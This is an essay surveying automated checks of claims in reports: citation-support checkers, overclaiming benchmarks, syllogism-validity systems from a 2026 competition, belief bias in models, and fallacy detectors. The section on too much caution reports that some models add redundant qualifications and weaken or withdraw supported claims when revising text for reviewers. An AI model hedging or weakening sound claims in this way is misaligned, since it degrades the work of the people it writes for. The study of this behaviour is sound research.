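Simple word overlap beat four capable models given the ordinary prompt, probably in part because overlap scores can take many values and so rarely tie, and because a calibrated claim tends to repeat the passage's hedges. Overlap is still a poor test of support in general. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, found that passages supporting a claim and passages refuting it shared almost the same proportion of words with it.

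### What the violation rates mean

Ties count as violations, so a violation rate of 47.2% does not mean that the judges preferred the exaggeration almost half the time. The published figures for the strict prompt are enough to estimate how many violations were ties. Of the four judges' 792 results, 598 were in the right order. Each result had a margin of 1, 0 or −1, and the margins add up to about 597 (0.754 × 792). The judges therefore reversed the order only about once, and the other 193 violations were ties or unreadable replies.

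The paper doesn't separate ties where the judge accepted both claims from ties where it rejected both. The difference matters because accepting both lets an overclaim through, while rejecting both throws out a good sentence. The paper's figures still show that, with the strict prompt, the judges wrongly rejected at most 24.5% of the calibrated claims, and the true figure could be far lower.

The different label scales make the margins hard to compare. The strict prompt has no half mark, so every correct ordering earns a full point. The violation rates are safer to compare, because a scale with fewer values should produce more ties, and the strict prompt did better in spite of that. The prompt with irrelevant criteria also used the two-value scale and did about as badly as the ordinary prompt, so the scale can't explain the improvement. (It isn't a neutral comparison either, since it told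 the judges to look at the wrong things.)

The team chose passages with clear limits and wrote the overclaims themselves, so the results don't measure how often writers overclaim or what share of overclaims a judge would miss in an ordinary report. The judges did best on relation pairs under the ordinary prompt, probably because the wording visibly changes from "is associated with" to "causes". This suggests that sentence 4 is among the easier overclaims to catch.

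### Do strict checkers reject good claims?

A checker can catch every unsupported claim by rejecting everything, so its catch rate means little unless we also know how many supported claims it rejects. Goo's team tested five checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled. The most lenient checker caught 54% of the unsupported claims and accepted 90% of the supported ones. The strictest caught 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of the supported ones. GPT-4o was not much better, catching 92% and accepting 46%.

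Three of the checkers gave continuous scores, which let the team compare them at different cut-offs. They were about equally accurate. Given a random supported claim-source pair and a random unsupported one, each checker would score the supported pair higher between 87% and 90% of the time. The strict checkers differed mostly in setting a higher threshold for support, rather than in being more accurate. When the team ran all five checkers on the same generated answers, the share of citations marked unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

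Judges seem to do better than this with the strict ForceBench prompt. They accepted the calibrated claim and rejected the strengthened one in 75.5% of pairs, so they accepted at least 75.5% of the calibrated claims. But the researchers had worded those claims to stay within what the passage supports, and ordinary sentences are rarely worded so carefully.

Other studies have found a lot of wrongful rejection:

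- In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims made in peer reviews, researchers examined 150 checker errors on one set of claims by hand. In 83 of them the checker had found the right passage but refused to call the claim supported because a fine detail, such as an exact count, was missing.
- *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for 33.7% of supported scientific claims, and Llama 3.1 for 24.0%.
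- *Beyond fabrication* (2026) looked at numbers in papers written by AI agents. A strict rule-based checker accepted 13% of claims that did not trace to their source, but only about a third of those that did. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted nearly all the traceable claims and 36% of the others.

The last study also suggests a use for a strict checker. In a held-out sample, 51 of the 52 claims accepted by both the rule and the model were traceable. An editor could accept such claims without further review and spend the time on the rest.

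A checker's performance also depends on the examples used to choose its cut-off. Goo's team set a cut-off to catch 90% of bad citations, using passages from elsewhere in the same research paper as examples of bad sources. These were easy to reject. The same cut-off caught only 37% of claims paired with a passage that was on topic but that people had judged not to support them. A checker tuned on irrelevant sources can therefore miss most of the sources that are relevant but too weak. Choosing a new cut-off with harder examples fixed this, but it also flagged more good citations for review.

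### Degrees of support

A yes-or-no verdict gives the same answer for a sentence that needs one word changed and a sentence with no support at all. Haan (2025), in *SemanticCite*, describes a system with four labels and gives an example of each:

| Label | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The human genome has about 20,000 protein-coding genes | Gives the same number |
| Partially supported | Exercise guarantees a 50% cut in cardiovascular risk | Up to 50% in some studies, and results vary |
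| Unsupported | Coffee cures cancer | Compounds in coffee may lower the risk of some cancers, but the evidence is inconclusive |
| Uncertain | Vitamin D prevents all cases of osteoporosis | Effectiveness varies with age, dose and existing deficiency |

The labels help with editing, since the exercise sentence needs a qualifier and the coffee sentence should probably be cut. But two careful people could easily label these sentences differently, because the last three examples are all overclaims and the vitamin D source looks clear enough to rule out "all cases".

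Haan trained small models to assign the labels. The two larger ones chose the right label for about 66% of 112 test items. They scored about 84% on a weighted measure that gives partial credit for near misses, but a model that was one step off on every item would still get 67% on that measure. The correct labels came from GPT-4.1, not from people, so both figures measure agreement with another model.

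Before checking a citation, SemanticCite removes the names of the source's authors. For example, it changes "Smith et al. found that exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%" to "Exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%". This makes the claim easier to compare with a passage, but it also turns a report of one finding into a statement of general fact. A checker could then mark the writer down for an overclaim that SemanticCite introduced.

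Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, used similar labels and compared a judge model's labels with those of human annotators. They asked 14 models to answer 222 artificial clinical questions from medical guidelines, with an exact quotation for each claim. The judge labelled how much of each claim the quotation supported. On 70 cases, its kappa with two human annotators was 0.86 and 0.81, about the same as the annotators' kappa with each other (0.85). Both annotators co-wrote the paper, but they did not see the judge's labels.

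The results also give some idea of how often overclaims occur when nobody plants them. Across the 14 models, 7,049 claims had an exact quotation, and 3,147 of them were not fully supported, including two that the quotation contradicted. In 2,725 cases the model had added something that wasn't in the quotation, such as the week of pregnancy in which to start taking aspirin. It had exaggerated the strength of a recommendation in 293 cases and broadened the population it applied to in 115. Only 12 claims turned an association into a cause. Guidelines consist largely of recommendations, so causal overclaims may be more common in other kinds of report, such as those about social policy. Each claim went into only one category, so some of those counted as additions may also have had a second fault.

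Many of the additions were supported by the source, though not by the quotations the checker was given. The quotations fully supported only 37% of Claude Opus 5's claims, but when a model searched the guideline sections that Opus had read, it found support for enough of the others to bring the total to 85%.

### Too much caution

ForceBench penalises claims that are too strong but not claims that are too weak. It would count "Phone bans might conceivably be connected with scores in some schools" as calibrated with almost any source on the subject. A writer can therefore satisfy a strict checker by hedging everything.

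In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that some models add unsupported qualifications when revising text. They gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from 20 computer-science papers that predate ChatGPT, one paragraph at a time, and asked them to revise each one to hold up under peer review. The team then counted qualifications with no basis in that paragraph. In paragraphs that analysed results, the original authors had written 0.04 of these per 100 words, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 0.08 and GPT-6 Astra wrote 1.30. Across all the paragraphs, GPT-6 Astra also weakened or narrowed 38% of the authors' claims and explicitly withdrew another 7.9%.

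Two PhD students compared 58 of those claims with the full papers, using rewrites in which GPT-6 Astra had tried to address a reviewer's likely concerns. An automated coder had marked most of these claims as withdrawn. The students agreed that the model had changed 48 of the claims, and both judged 28 of the changes justified and 10 unnecessary. The model had changed 20 claims that both students found overstated or contradicted by the results, and only 4 that both found supported. One of those four was that one set of summaries simplified its material more than another, which the paper's readability scores confirmed. The model did not have those scores, and wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

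The extra qualifications were harder to defend. The students checked 60 of them, including 36 by GPT-6 Astra. Both students agreed that, of the 60, 36 were redundant, 16 were justified and 3 were wrong.

The team also tried to automate the comparison. They gave a judge model a list of each paper's methods and results and asked it to label all 482 claims in the original paragraphs. Two other PhD students labelled 40 of the claims. They agreed with 9 of the judge's 12 "supported" labels and none of its 12 "overstated" labels. Twelve is a small sample, but if each "overstated" label had a 50% chance of being right, all twelve would be wrong only about once in 4,000 times. Liao's team drew no conclusions from the judge's labels.

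The wording of the request mattered here, as it did in ForceBench. None of the models added unsupported qualifications when asked only to polish a paragraph, but asking for scientific accuracy, without mentioning reviewers, was enough to produce most of the effect. Automated reviewers also seem to encourage these qualifications. Deleting them from rewritten paragraphs lowered the overall scores given by two reviewer models by an average of 0.82 points out of 10, although other content lost in the deletion may explain some of the drop. Four human readers rated GPT-6 Astra's more defensive versions less readable than its polished ones (5.05 against 5.75 on a seven-point scale).

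### What one source can't show

A writer can word every sentence carefully and still mislead by leaving out contrary evidence. Haan lists this selective citation among the errors that damage research. SemanticCite compares a claim with one source at a time, so it misses contrary findings in other papers. It can also miss a contrary finding in the cited paper, because it gives its model only the three short excerpts that best match the claim.

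Checking sources separately can also be too harsh. If a sentence makes two points and cites a source for each, SemanticCite may label both citations partially supported even though together they support the whole sentence. Measures of citation recall that combine a sentence's sources avoid this problem, but they still use only the sources the writer chose.

Several weak sources can also look like a strong case. Suppose a report cites and accurately describes three studies that each found higher scores after a phone ban, then concludes that bans probably raise scores. To use invented numbers, suppose there was a 20% chance beforehand that bans raise scores, and that a study like these finds a rise 60% of the time if they do and 30% of the time if they don't. One such finding doubles the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. Three independent findings raise the odds to 2:1, or 67%.

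If all three studies used the same year's results, and the exam was easier that year, they are not independent. In the worst case, the second and third add nothing, and the probability stays at 33%. If the studies are independent but the writer left out seven others that found no rise, each omitted study multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.7, and the probability that bans work falls to about 4%. The report's three citations and the sentences describing them would be the same in all of these cases.

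## Can language models tell whether a conclusion follows from its premises?

The checks described so far compare sentences with sources, but they don't test whether a conclusion follows from those sentences. Deductive arguments are the easiest place to start, because validity has an exact definition and a verdict on a short argument is either right or wrong. When an argument is short and states all its premises, automated systems can be very accurate, and several made no mistakes in a 2026 competition. The best systems often use a language model to translate the English into logic and an ordinary program to check validity, which works well as long as the translation is correct.

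### Belief bias

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, which together relate three categories. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, give these two among their examples:

- All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore, some dogs are cats.
- No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. Therefore, some dogs are canines.

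The argument concluding that some dogs are cats is valid if at least one canine exists, because its premises imply that any canine is both a dog and a cat. The argument concluding that some dogs are canines is invalid, although its conclusion is true. No dogs are cats and no tables are cats, but it doesn't follow that some dogs are tables.

Someone with a belief bias tends to reject the valid argument and accept the invalid one. Researchers who study language models usually call this a content effect. Bertolazzi's team measured it with 1,280 syllogisms about familiar categories such as labradors, dogs and canines, keeping 30% of them for testing. These are the accuracies of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, when it answered immediately and when it reasoned step by step first:

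| Argument | Conclusion | Immediate answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Believable | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid | Unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | Believable | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid | Unbelievable | 98.0% | 100.0% |

The model was nearly perfect when a conclusion's believability matched its validity, and wrong more than a third of the time when the two conflicted. Having the model reason before answering removed most of the gap. The ten models in the study had between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), which is small by current standards. The table is therefore better evidence of the kind of error to look for than of how often the best models now make it.

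### Validity inside the model

Bertolazzi's team also looked for the source of the bias in the models' internal computations. As a model processes text, each layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. The team recorded the vectors just before the model gave its answer, then subtracted the average vector for syllogisms it called invalid from the average for those it called valid. The difference is a direction from "invalid" to "valid". They found a direction from "false" to "true" in the same way, by asking the model about single statements such as "some dogs are cats".

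The two directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models the paper focuses on. For comparison, the validity direction's cosine similarity to directions for two other distinctions, harmful versus harmless requests and broader versus narrower categories, was always between −0.17 and 0.13.

To test whether the overlap between the truth and validity directions affects answers, the researchers added the truth direction to a layer, or subtracted it, while the model was judging validity. At some of the later layers this reversed a large share of the verdicts, and the validity direction had a similar effect on judgements of truth. So the models seem to use partly the same mechanism to judge validity and truth. Some of the overlap may arise only because "valid" and "true" are both words of approval,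 unlike "broader category".

The overlap also doesn't fully explain the bias. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, higher similarity went with a larger content effect. But having models reason before answering greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity. Bertolazzi's team suggest, but didn't test, that models acquire the overlap in training because most written valid arguments also have true premises.

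Their last experiment tried to remove the bias. They took the average vector from the validity task, subtracted the average from the truth task, multiplied the result by 1.5 and added it to one layer. They measured the content effect as the average number of points by which accuracy was higher when belief pointed to the right answer:

- In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 35 points to 7, but accuracy only rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before and merely spread them more evenly between believable and unbelievable conclusions.
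- In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 21 points to 4 and accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. That accuracy is identical, to two decimal places, to the figure for the same model when it reasoned first. This may be a coincidence, but it would be worth repeating the experiment before relying on it.

Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* that similar interventions, developed on syllogisms, transfer partially to other kinds of tasks.

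### The SemEval competition

The largest recent comparison of methods is SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition in which teams built systems to judge whether syllogisms are valid, regardless of whether they are believable. Its four parts covered English syllogisms, English syllogisms mixed with irrelevant premises, and the same two tasks in 12 languages.

The organisers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) count 240 that are valid and believable, 240 valid and unbelievable, 234 invalid and believable, and 246 invalid and unbelievable. The wording is deliberately varied, so a premise might read "It is certain that no fish belong to the class of mammals" instead of "No fish are mammals". The scored English test had another 191 syllogisms.

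The competition's content effect compares accuracy across the four groups. Writing VB for the percentage of valid, believable syllogisms that a system gets right, and VU, IB and IU for the other three groups,

content effect = (|VB − VU| + |IB − IU| + |VB − IB| + |VU − IU|) / 4

and a system's final score is

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

Both accuracy and content effect are on a scale from 0 to 100. With an accuracy of 95 and a content effect of 5, the score is 95 / (1 + ln 6) = 95 / 2.79, or about 34. (Entering the content effect as 0.05 by mistake would give about 91.)

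This content effect measures more than belief bias. Its first two terms compare believable with unbelievable arguments, but the last two compare valid with invalid ones. A system that ignores content and calls almost everything invalid would therefore have a large content effect and no belief bias. The measure used by Bertolazzi's team only compares believable conclusions with unbelievable ones.

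The score also falls very sharply after the first mistake. Two teams got 190 of the 191 syllogisms right and scored 57.68, while a team that got 187 right scored 95.81, because its four mistakes happened to fall almost evenly across the groups. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out how much of this is luck. Suppose a system has the same chance *a* of being right in every group, and each group has *N* syllogisms. Its measured content effect will still, on average, be about

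200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN)).

For a system that is 98% accurate, with 48 syllogisms in each group, this comes to 2.3, which lowers its score to about 45. When Kartáč's team compared the submissions with simulated systems of this kind, only four submissions had a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce. Accuracy is therefore a better guide to most of the results than the official score.

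### How the best systems did it

At least nine of the 35 entries in the English part scored a perfect 100. One of them, described in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026), used a language model only to rewrite each syllogism in a standard form, then looked up the answer in a table.

A table is enough because there are so few kinds of syllogism. Each of the three sentences has one of four forms ("all A are B", "no A are B", "some A are B" or "some A are not B"), and the shared category can be placed in the two premises in four ways. There are therefore 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible syllogisms, of which 24 are valid. In the argument that some dogs are cats, both premises are "all" sentences, the conclusion is a "some" sentence, and the shared category, canines, is the subject of both premises. That combination is in the table. The table has no entry with two "no"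 premises and a "some" conclusion, so the other argument is invalid whatever its categories are.

Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also got a perfect score using a table. But the table made little difference to the accuracy of Muhamad's system. The model they used for rewriting, Gemini 3 Flash, got 98.4% of the English test right when they asked it directly for a verdict. Belief bias on short English syllogisms is probably now a small problem for strong models.

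Other teams trained models to judge syllogisms directly:

- Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a comparatively small model on artificial syllogisms generated by rules, and penalised it during training for relying on plausibility. It got every verdict right in the multilingual part and in the English part with irrelevant premises.
- Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, replaced real categories with abstract placeholders in their training data and reached 96.3% on English syllogisms.
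- Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used models with fewer than a billion parameters. One reached 93.2% from the English text, but the same kind of model, trained and tested on logical formulas alone, reached only 66.5%.

Training on syllogisms may teach a model little about validity beyond the 256 syllogism patterns, and a table of valid syllogisms can't be used to judge any other kind of argument. Teams' scores varied more in the hardest part of the competition, which included 12 languages and irrelevant premises. One of the top five systems in that part got every verdict right, and the other four got between 85% and 91% right.

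### Translating an argument into logic

A more general approach replaces the table with a program that can check any argument written in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about all or some things. FregeLogic, the system built by Akinfaderin and Diallo, uses such a program to settle close votes:

1. Five classifiers, each a language model with its own prompt, vote on whether the syllogism is valid. If at least four agree, their verdict stands.
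2. If the vote is 3 to 2, a language model lists the three categories and identifies the form of each sentence.
3. Code turns each sentence into a formula.
4. Z3, an automated solver, checks whether the premises can all be true together. If they can't, the majority vote stands, because contradictory premises entail every conclusion.
5. Z3 then combines the premises with the denial of the conclusion. If there is no possible situation in which all of these are true, the argument is valid.

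For the argument that some dogs are cats, Z3 would receive:

- ∀x (canine(x) → cat(x)): every canine is a cat.
- ∀x (canine(x) → dog(x)): every canine is a dog.
- ∃x canine(x): there is at least one canine.
- ¬∃x (dog(x) ∧ cat(x)): nothing is both a dog and a cat.

The canine in the third line would have to be both a cat and a dog, which the fourth line rules out. The four statements can't all be true, so the argument is valid. Z3 would return the same result if the words were "blick", "dax" and "wug".

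In tests on the training data, the vote alone was 93.4% accurate and the full system 94.3%. Z3 decided 76 of the 960 cases. It changed the majority's answer in 30 of them, correctly in 19 and wrongly in 11, for a net gain of eight syllogisms. Akinfaderin and Diallo's figures only weakly support what they think is happening, which is that split votes are a sign of belief bias and Z3 corrects it. Believability made less than two points' difference to the classifiers' accuracy even before Z3 was applied, and Z3 mostly corrected a tendency to call invalid arguments valid.

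UFAL-CUNI, the system built by Kartáč's team, sends every argument to a theorem prover called Prover9 and uses a much smaller language model, with 4 billion parameters, to translate the sentences into formulas. The model translates one sentence at a time and receives its earlier translations so that it can reuse the same names for the same categories. It writes the formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting notation common in training data, and a set of rules converts them to Prover9's format. Prover9 then tries to derive the conclusion. To find which premises an argument needs, the system removes each one in turn and checks whether the proof still works.

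UFAL-CUNI was 95.3% accurate on the English test. The team also tried several variations on 500 of the training syllogisms, all with the same language model:

| Set-up | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes LaTeX, Prover9 decides | 95.8% | 2.3 |
| Model writes Prover9's own format, Prover9 decides | 86.0% | 12.2 |
| Model writes LaTeX and then decides | 79.2% | 20.2 |
| Model judges the English directly | 84.2% | 14.7 |

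The small model was much better at translating arguments than at judging them. Having the formulas didn't help it judge, perhaps because they still contained words like "bird" and "fish" that could trigger a belief bias. The notation also mattered, since 18% of the model's formulas had syntax errors when it wrote directly in Prover9's format.

### When the program checks a different argument

A prover checks only the formulas it receives. If the text was translated into formulas incorrectly, a verdict that is correct for those formulas can still be wrong for the text.

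One of FregeLogic's errors involved the premise "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass. FregeLogic seems to have translated this as "No humans are made of glass", so Z3 rejected a valid argument. UFAL-CUNI made a similar mistake when it translated "not composed of computers" as a new category, "noncomputer", with no logical connection to the category "computer" in the premises.

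Errors like these usually make a valid argument look invalid, because a proof needs every part to fit. An invalid argument with a random error will probably still be invalid. When Akinfaderin and Diallo let Z3 decide every case, it correctly classified 97.6% of the invalid syllogisms but only 52.2% of the valid ones. In the split votes, all 11 of its errors were valid arguments that it rejected. Its content effect when it decided every case was 26, compared with about 3 for the full system, although believability hardly affected its accuracy.

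A translation error can also make a bad argument look good, which is worse for someone who wants to catch bad reasoning. Muhamad's team found this in syllogisms with irrelevant premises, where the model sometimes picked out an irrelevant sentence that happened to complete a valid argument. Their paper also prints an example of rewriting that changes the argument completely:

| | Original | As rewritten |
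|---|---|---|
| Premise | Some housecats enjoy chasing mice | All felines are animals |
| Premise | Any animal that enjoys chasing mice is a feline | All cats are animals |
| Conclusion | All cats are animals | All cats are felines |

The rewritten argument leaves out the mice and uses the original conclusion as a premise. This may be a mistake in preparing the example rather than the system's output. Both arguments are invalid, so a test of accuracy would count the verdict as correct. But if the rewriting had used the same three sentences with "all cats are animals" as the conclusion, the argument would have been valid, and the program would have approved it. A model that is biased toward text that makes sense could easily repair an invalid argument in this way.

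Some translations have to add a premise. Prover9 allows a category to be empty, but the competition assumes that every category has members, so UFAL-CUNI adds premises saying so. This is harmless for a category like dogs, which clearly has members, but it might not be in a report. An invented example is "All perfect vaccines prevent every infection, and all perfect vaccines are vaccines, so some vaccines prevent every infection." The conclusion follows only if a perfect vaccine exists, but a system that always adds that premise would label the argument valid.

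Other sentences have more than one reasonable translation. Five of UFAL-CUNI's errors came from premises such as "It is not true that any flower is a plant". The system translated this as "some flowers are not plants", but the competition's answers are based on the reading "no flowers are plants". If roses are flowers, the conclusion "some roses are not plants" follows from the competition's reading but not from the system's. Most English speakers would probably choose the competition's reading, but a program that returns only "valid" or "invalid" doesn't show that the premise had more than one.

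### Wrong answers in the answer key

Kartáč's team examined the 21 errors on their 500 syllogisms and attributed only two to their own system. Ten were mistakes in the competition's labels, and the other nine came from differences between first-order logic and the rules for syllogisms. The organisers appear to have removed the labelling mistakes from the scored test, but not the cases where the two kinds of logic differ.

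One such difference affects how to interpret an error that Muhamad's team discuss: "No bikes are cars. Every bike is a vehicle. Therefore, some vehicles are bikes." The official answer is "invalid", and they attribute their model's answer of "valid" to belief bias. But if bikes exist, which the competition assumes, the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. The argument breaks the rules for syllogisms because bikes appear in all three sentences, but it is valid in the ordinary sense. A system that judged ordinary validity instead of following the competition's rules would lose points on examples like this.

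### Longer texts

A longer argument gives a translator more chances to make a mistake. On the scored test, Kartáč's team attribute wrong verdicts on four of the 191 arguments (about 2%) to bad translation. Each argument had three sentences. If errors are independent and equally likely in every sentence, a 40-sentence argument would avoid such errors about 75% of the time. At the rate at which Z3 alone accepted valid syllogisms, a valid ten-sentence argument would be accepted about 11% of the time. These rough estimates are probably too high for real reports, whose sentences are much more complicated than "all tablets are electronic devices".

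Specialised vocabulary can also make validity harder to judge. Akinfaderin and Diallo cite a 2025 study by Wysocka and colleagues in which language models given no task-specific examples scored between 23% and 70% on biomedical syllogisms.

Two further problems matter more as texts get longer. One is keeping names consistent. If a report refers to "pupils" in one section and "students" in another, the translator has to decide whether they are the same people. Treating them as different can make a valid argument look invalid, while merging them can create an argument the writer never made. Muhamad's team saw the first error when their program treated the Italian words for "plant" and "plants" as unrelated categories.

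The other problem is that a report may contradict itself. If a 50-page report contains the claims that all the schools banned phones and, elsewhere, that one of them didn't, its statements entail anything, so a simple prover would mark every conclusion in it as valid. FregeLogic's consistency check would detect the contradiction, but for a long report it would also need to find and set aside the conflicting statements. Knowing about the contradiction would help an editor, at least if it was in the report and not introduced by the translator.

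### Arguments with unstated premises

The competition's valid syllogisms include every premise the conclusion needs, apart from the assumption that the categories have members, but arguments in reports usually leave some premises out. For example, a prover given a faithful translation of the phone passage would return "invalid". That is correct but not very helpful, because nearly every argument from evidence to a cause would get the same verdict. Most common fallacies also need a different test, because the fault is often in the meaning of the words or the weakness of the evidence.

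A translator could instead supply the missing premise, such as "when scores rise after a ban, the ban raised them". The argument would then be valid and the prover would accept it. The case for the ban would be no stronger, but an editor who saw only the prover's result could easily think the ban was better supported.

The translation is more useful if the system lists the premises it added. Suppose it reports that sentence 4, which credits the ban with the rise in scores, follows only if scores would not have risen without the ban. An editor can then look for evidence of that premise, and a citation check can test whether a source supports it. Unlike a citation check, the prover can confirm that the conclusion follows once the premise is added and that the proof fails without it. It can't determine whether the premise is true or whether the writer intended it.

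High accuracy on syllogisms shows little about whether a translator would disclose the premises it adds, because the test arguments rarely leave one out. To test this with the competition's own data, a tester could take the valid syllogisms that need both premises, which is most of them, delete one premise from each, and run the system again. A faithful system should stop calling those arguments valid. If it still calls "All canines are dogs, so some canines are mammals" valid, the translator has probably added from general knowledge that dogs are mammals, and it would probably also supply a report's missing premise when that premise is false.

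## Can language models assess arguments that are not strictly deductive?

Most arguments in research reports aren't meant to be deductively valid, so a judge has to decide how strongly their premises support their conclusions. Language models can often name the kind of reasoning an argument uses and the fallacy it resembles, but they are worse at deciding whether it commits that fallacy. Their ratings of overall quality match people's only loosely, though people also disagree with each other a great deal.

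### Why an invalid argument can be good

An appeal to expert opinion, like the case against the murder suspect, can be cogent without being valid. If a climatologist predicts that a region will get drier, she could be wrong, but a reader who knows nothing else about the region has good reason to believe her until contrary evidence turns up.

The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued more than sixty patterns of everyday reasoning, called argumentation schemes. Each scheme comes with critical questions for testing arguments of that kind. For an appeal to expert opinion, they include whether the person is really an expert and whether the subject falls within their field. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, give the example of a climate argument that cites a named climatologist. It satisfies the critical questions, so it is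 a good argument of its kind. If it cited a talk-show host instead, it would fail the first question and be a fallacious appeal to authority.

The phone passage is an argument from a sequence of events to a cause. An obvious critical question is whether something else, such as an easier exam, could have raised the scores, and the passage doesn't answer it.

### Logic, rhetoric and dialectic

Cogency is only one of the things people mean when they call an argument good. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, surveyed the main theories and grouped the qualities they describe into three dimensions:

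| Dimension | Main quality | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Cogency | Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises |
| Rhetorical | Effectiveness | Clarity, the writer's credibility, suitable language, emotional appeal, arrangement |
| Dialectical | Reasonableness | Being acceptable to the audience, helping to settle the issue, answering objections |

Small changes to the phone passage show how the three tests of cogency differ:

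- **Acceptability.** Suppose B reported head teachers' guesses instead of test results. Sentence 2 would still match its source, but a reader would have less reason to believe it.
- **Relevance.** Suppose sentence 3 said that pupils liked the new lunch menu, and C confirmed this. The sentence would be grounded and true but would have no bearing on whether the ban raised scores.
- **Sufficiency.** The original passage already fails this test.

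A citation check would pass the first three sentences in every version.

A single rating of "argument quality" can combine effectiveness, cogency and reasonableness. Opening the passage with a story about a boy who failed algebra because he was texting might make it more effective without making it more cogent. Adding scores from similar schools that kept phones would improve its cogency and reasonableness, because it would answer the objection about an easier exam. Answering parents who worry about reaching their children in an emergency would help settle whether schools should ban phones, but it wouldn't support the claim that the ban raised scores.

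### Naming the fallacy

Many tests of informal reasoning require a model to name the fallacy in a short argument. One, the LOGIC dataset, has 2,449 examples of 13 types of fallacy, mostly from quizzes and other teaching material. Sentence 4 of the phone passage would belong to its "false cause" class.

In *Beyond Logical Forms*, Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026) tried to improve models' accuracy on LOGIC without further training. One model explained what was wrong with each training example. A second model then read the examples and explanations for each class and extracted a few recurring patterns, which combine the argument's structure with typical wording. One pattern for a red herring describes an argument that shifts from the original issue to an irrelevant topic.

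When the prompt listed only the fallacies' names, six models chose the right fallacy for 55.8% to 62.7% of the test examples. With standard logical forms from a reference website, the range rose slightly to 57.8% to 65.4%. With the extracted patterns, it was 63.5% to 73.2%.

Every argument in LOGIC is fallacious, so these figures measure only how well a model names the fallacy in an argument already known to contain one. The patterns could also fit good arguments. For example, "Asserting P is true because it has not been disproven" describes a common fallacy, but it also roughly describes the argument that a drug probably doesn't damage the heart because large trials designed to detect such damage found none. The drug argument is better because it relies on a thorough search for evidence of harm.

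Papadopulos's team also tested their patterns on a set of Reddit comments that does have a "no fallacy" class. But when Singh and colleagues had annotators examine 30 comments from that class, only one was a good argument using a scheme that the benchmark associates with a fallacy.

### Do detectors react to the error or the pattern?

Singh and colleagues argue that this gap affects fallacy benchmarks in general. The "no fallacy" classes contain leftovers such as fragments, bare opinions and arguments that resemble none of the listed fallacies. Among 183 items across four benchmarks, the annotators found only three good arguments that used the same scheme as a fallacy. A detector that flagged every appeal to expert opinion could therefore get a low false-positive rate (the share of non-fallacious texts it flags), because the benchmarks contain hardly any legitimate appeals.

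To fill the gap, the team had a language model write two good arguments for each fallacious one, on the same topic and of similar length and style. The first used the same scheme properly (for a fallacious appeal to authority, it might cite a qualified expert), and the second used a different scheme. A second model then filtered out the failures, leaving 655 same-scheme and 738 different-scheme arguments for the main benchmark, CoCoLoFa, a set of comments on news stories.

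A small classifier trained on CoCoLoFa flagged 16.6% of the benchmark's own non-fallacious comments and 58.9% of the good same-scheme arguments as fallacious. It labelled 85.9% of the different-scheme arguments with the fallacy that matches the scheme they used, and only 0.4% with the original fallacy. For example, if a well-supported argument about a chain of consequences replaced a fallacious appeal to authority, the classifier would usually call the replacement a slippery slope. The topic and the artificial style can't explain this, since both kinds of replacement share them.

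Singh's team conclude that the classifier learned to identify which scheme an argument uses, but not whether the argument uses it correctly. I think the evidence supports the first claim better than the second. The classifier gave about 41% of the good same-scheme arguments their scheme's fallacy label, compared with 86% of the different-scheme ones. If it responded only to the scheme, the two rates should be about the same. The filter checked whether an argument answers its critical question only for the same-scheme arguments, so the difference may mean that the classifier has some ability to detect this. Human annotators confirmed 93.1% of a sample of the same-scheme arguments as good and 77.5% of a sample of the others, but that difference is too small to explain the gap by itself.

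The problem also appears in arguments that people wrote, although there are few to test. After a deliberate search, the annotators had confirmed 13 good arguments with a fallacy's scheme. The classifier flagged 7 of them, compared with 21 of 110 genuine arguments that used other schemes. It also flagged 26.2% of the non-fallacious arguments in Touché, a 2026 competition whose organisers had chosen those arguments for their resemblance to fallacies. It flagged 42.9% of the artificial arguments based on similar forum comments, so the artificial ones may exaggerate how often a detector would go wrong in practice.

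General-purpose language models had the same tendency, but it depended heavily on what they were asked. The middle columns of this table show how often each model flagged a text when it had to name the type of fallacy. The last column shows how the gap changed when the only question was whether the argument was fallacious.

| Model | Ordinary comments | Good same-scheme arguments | Same-scheme minus ordinary, yes/no question |
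|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | −7.7 points |
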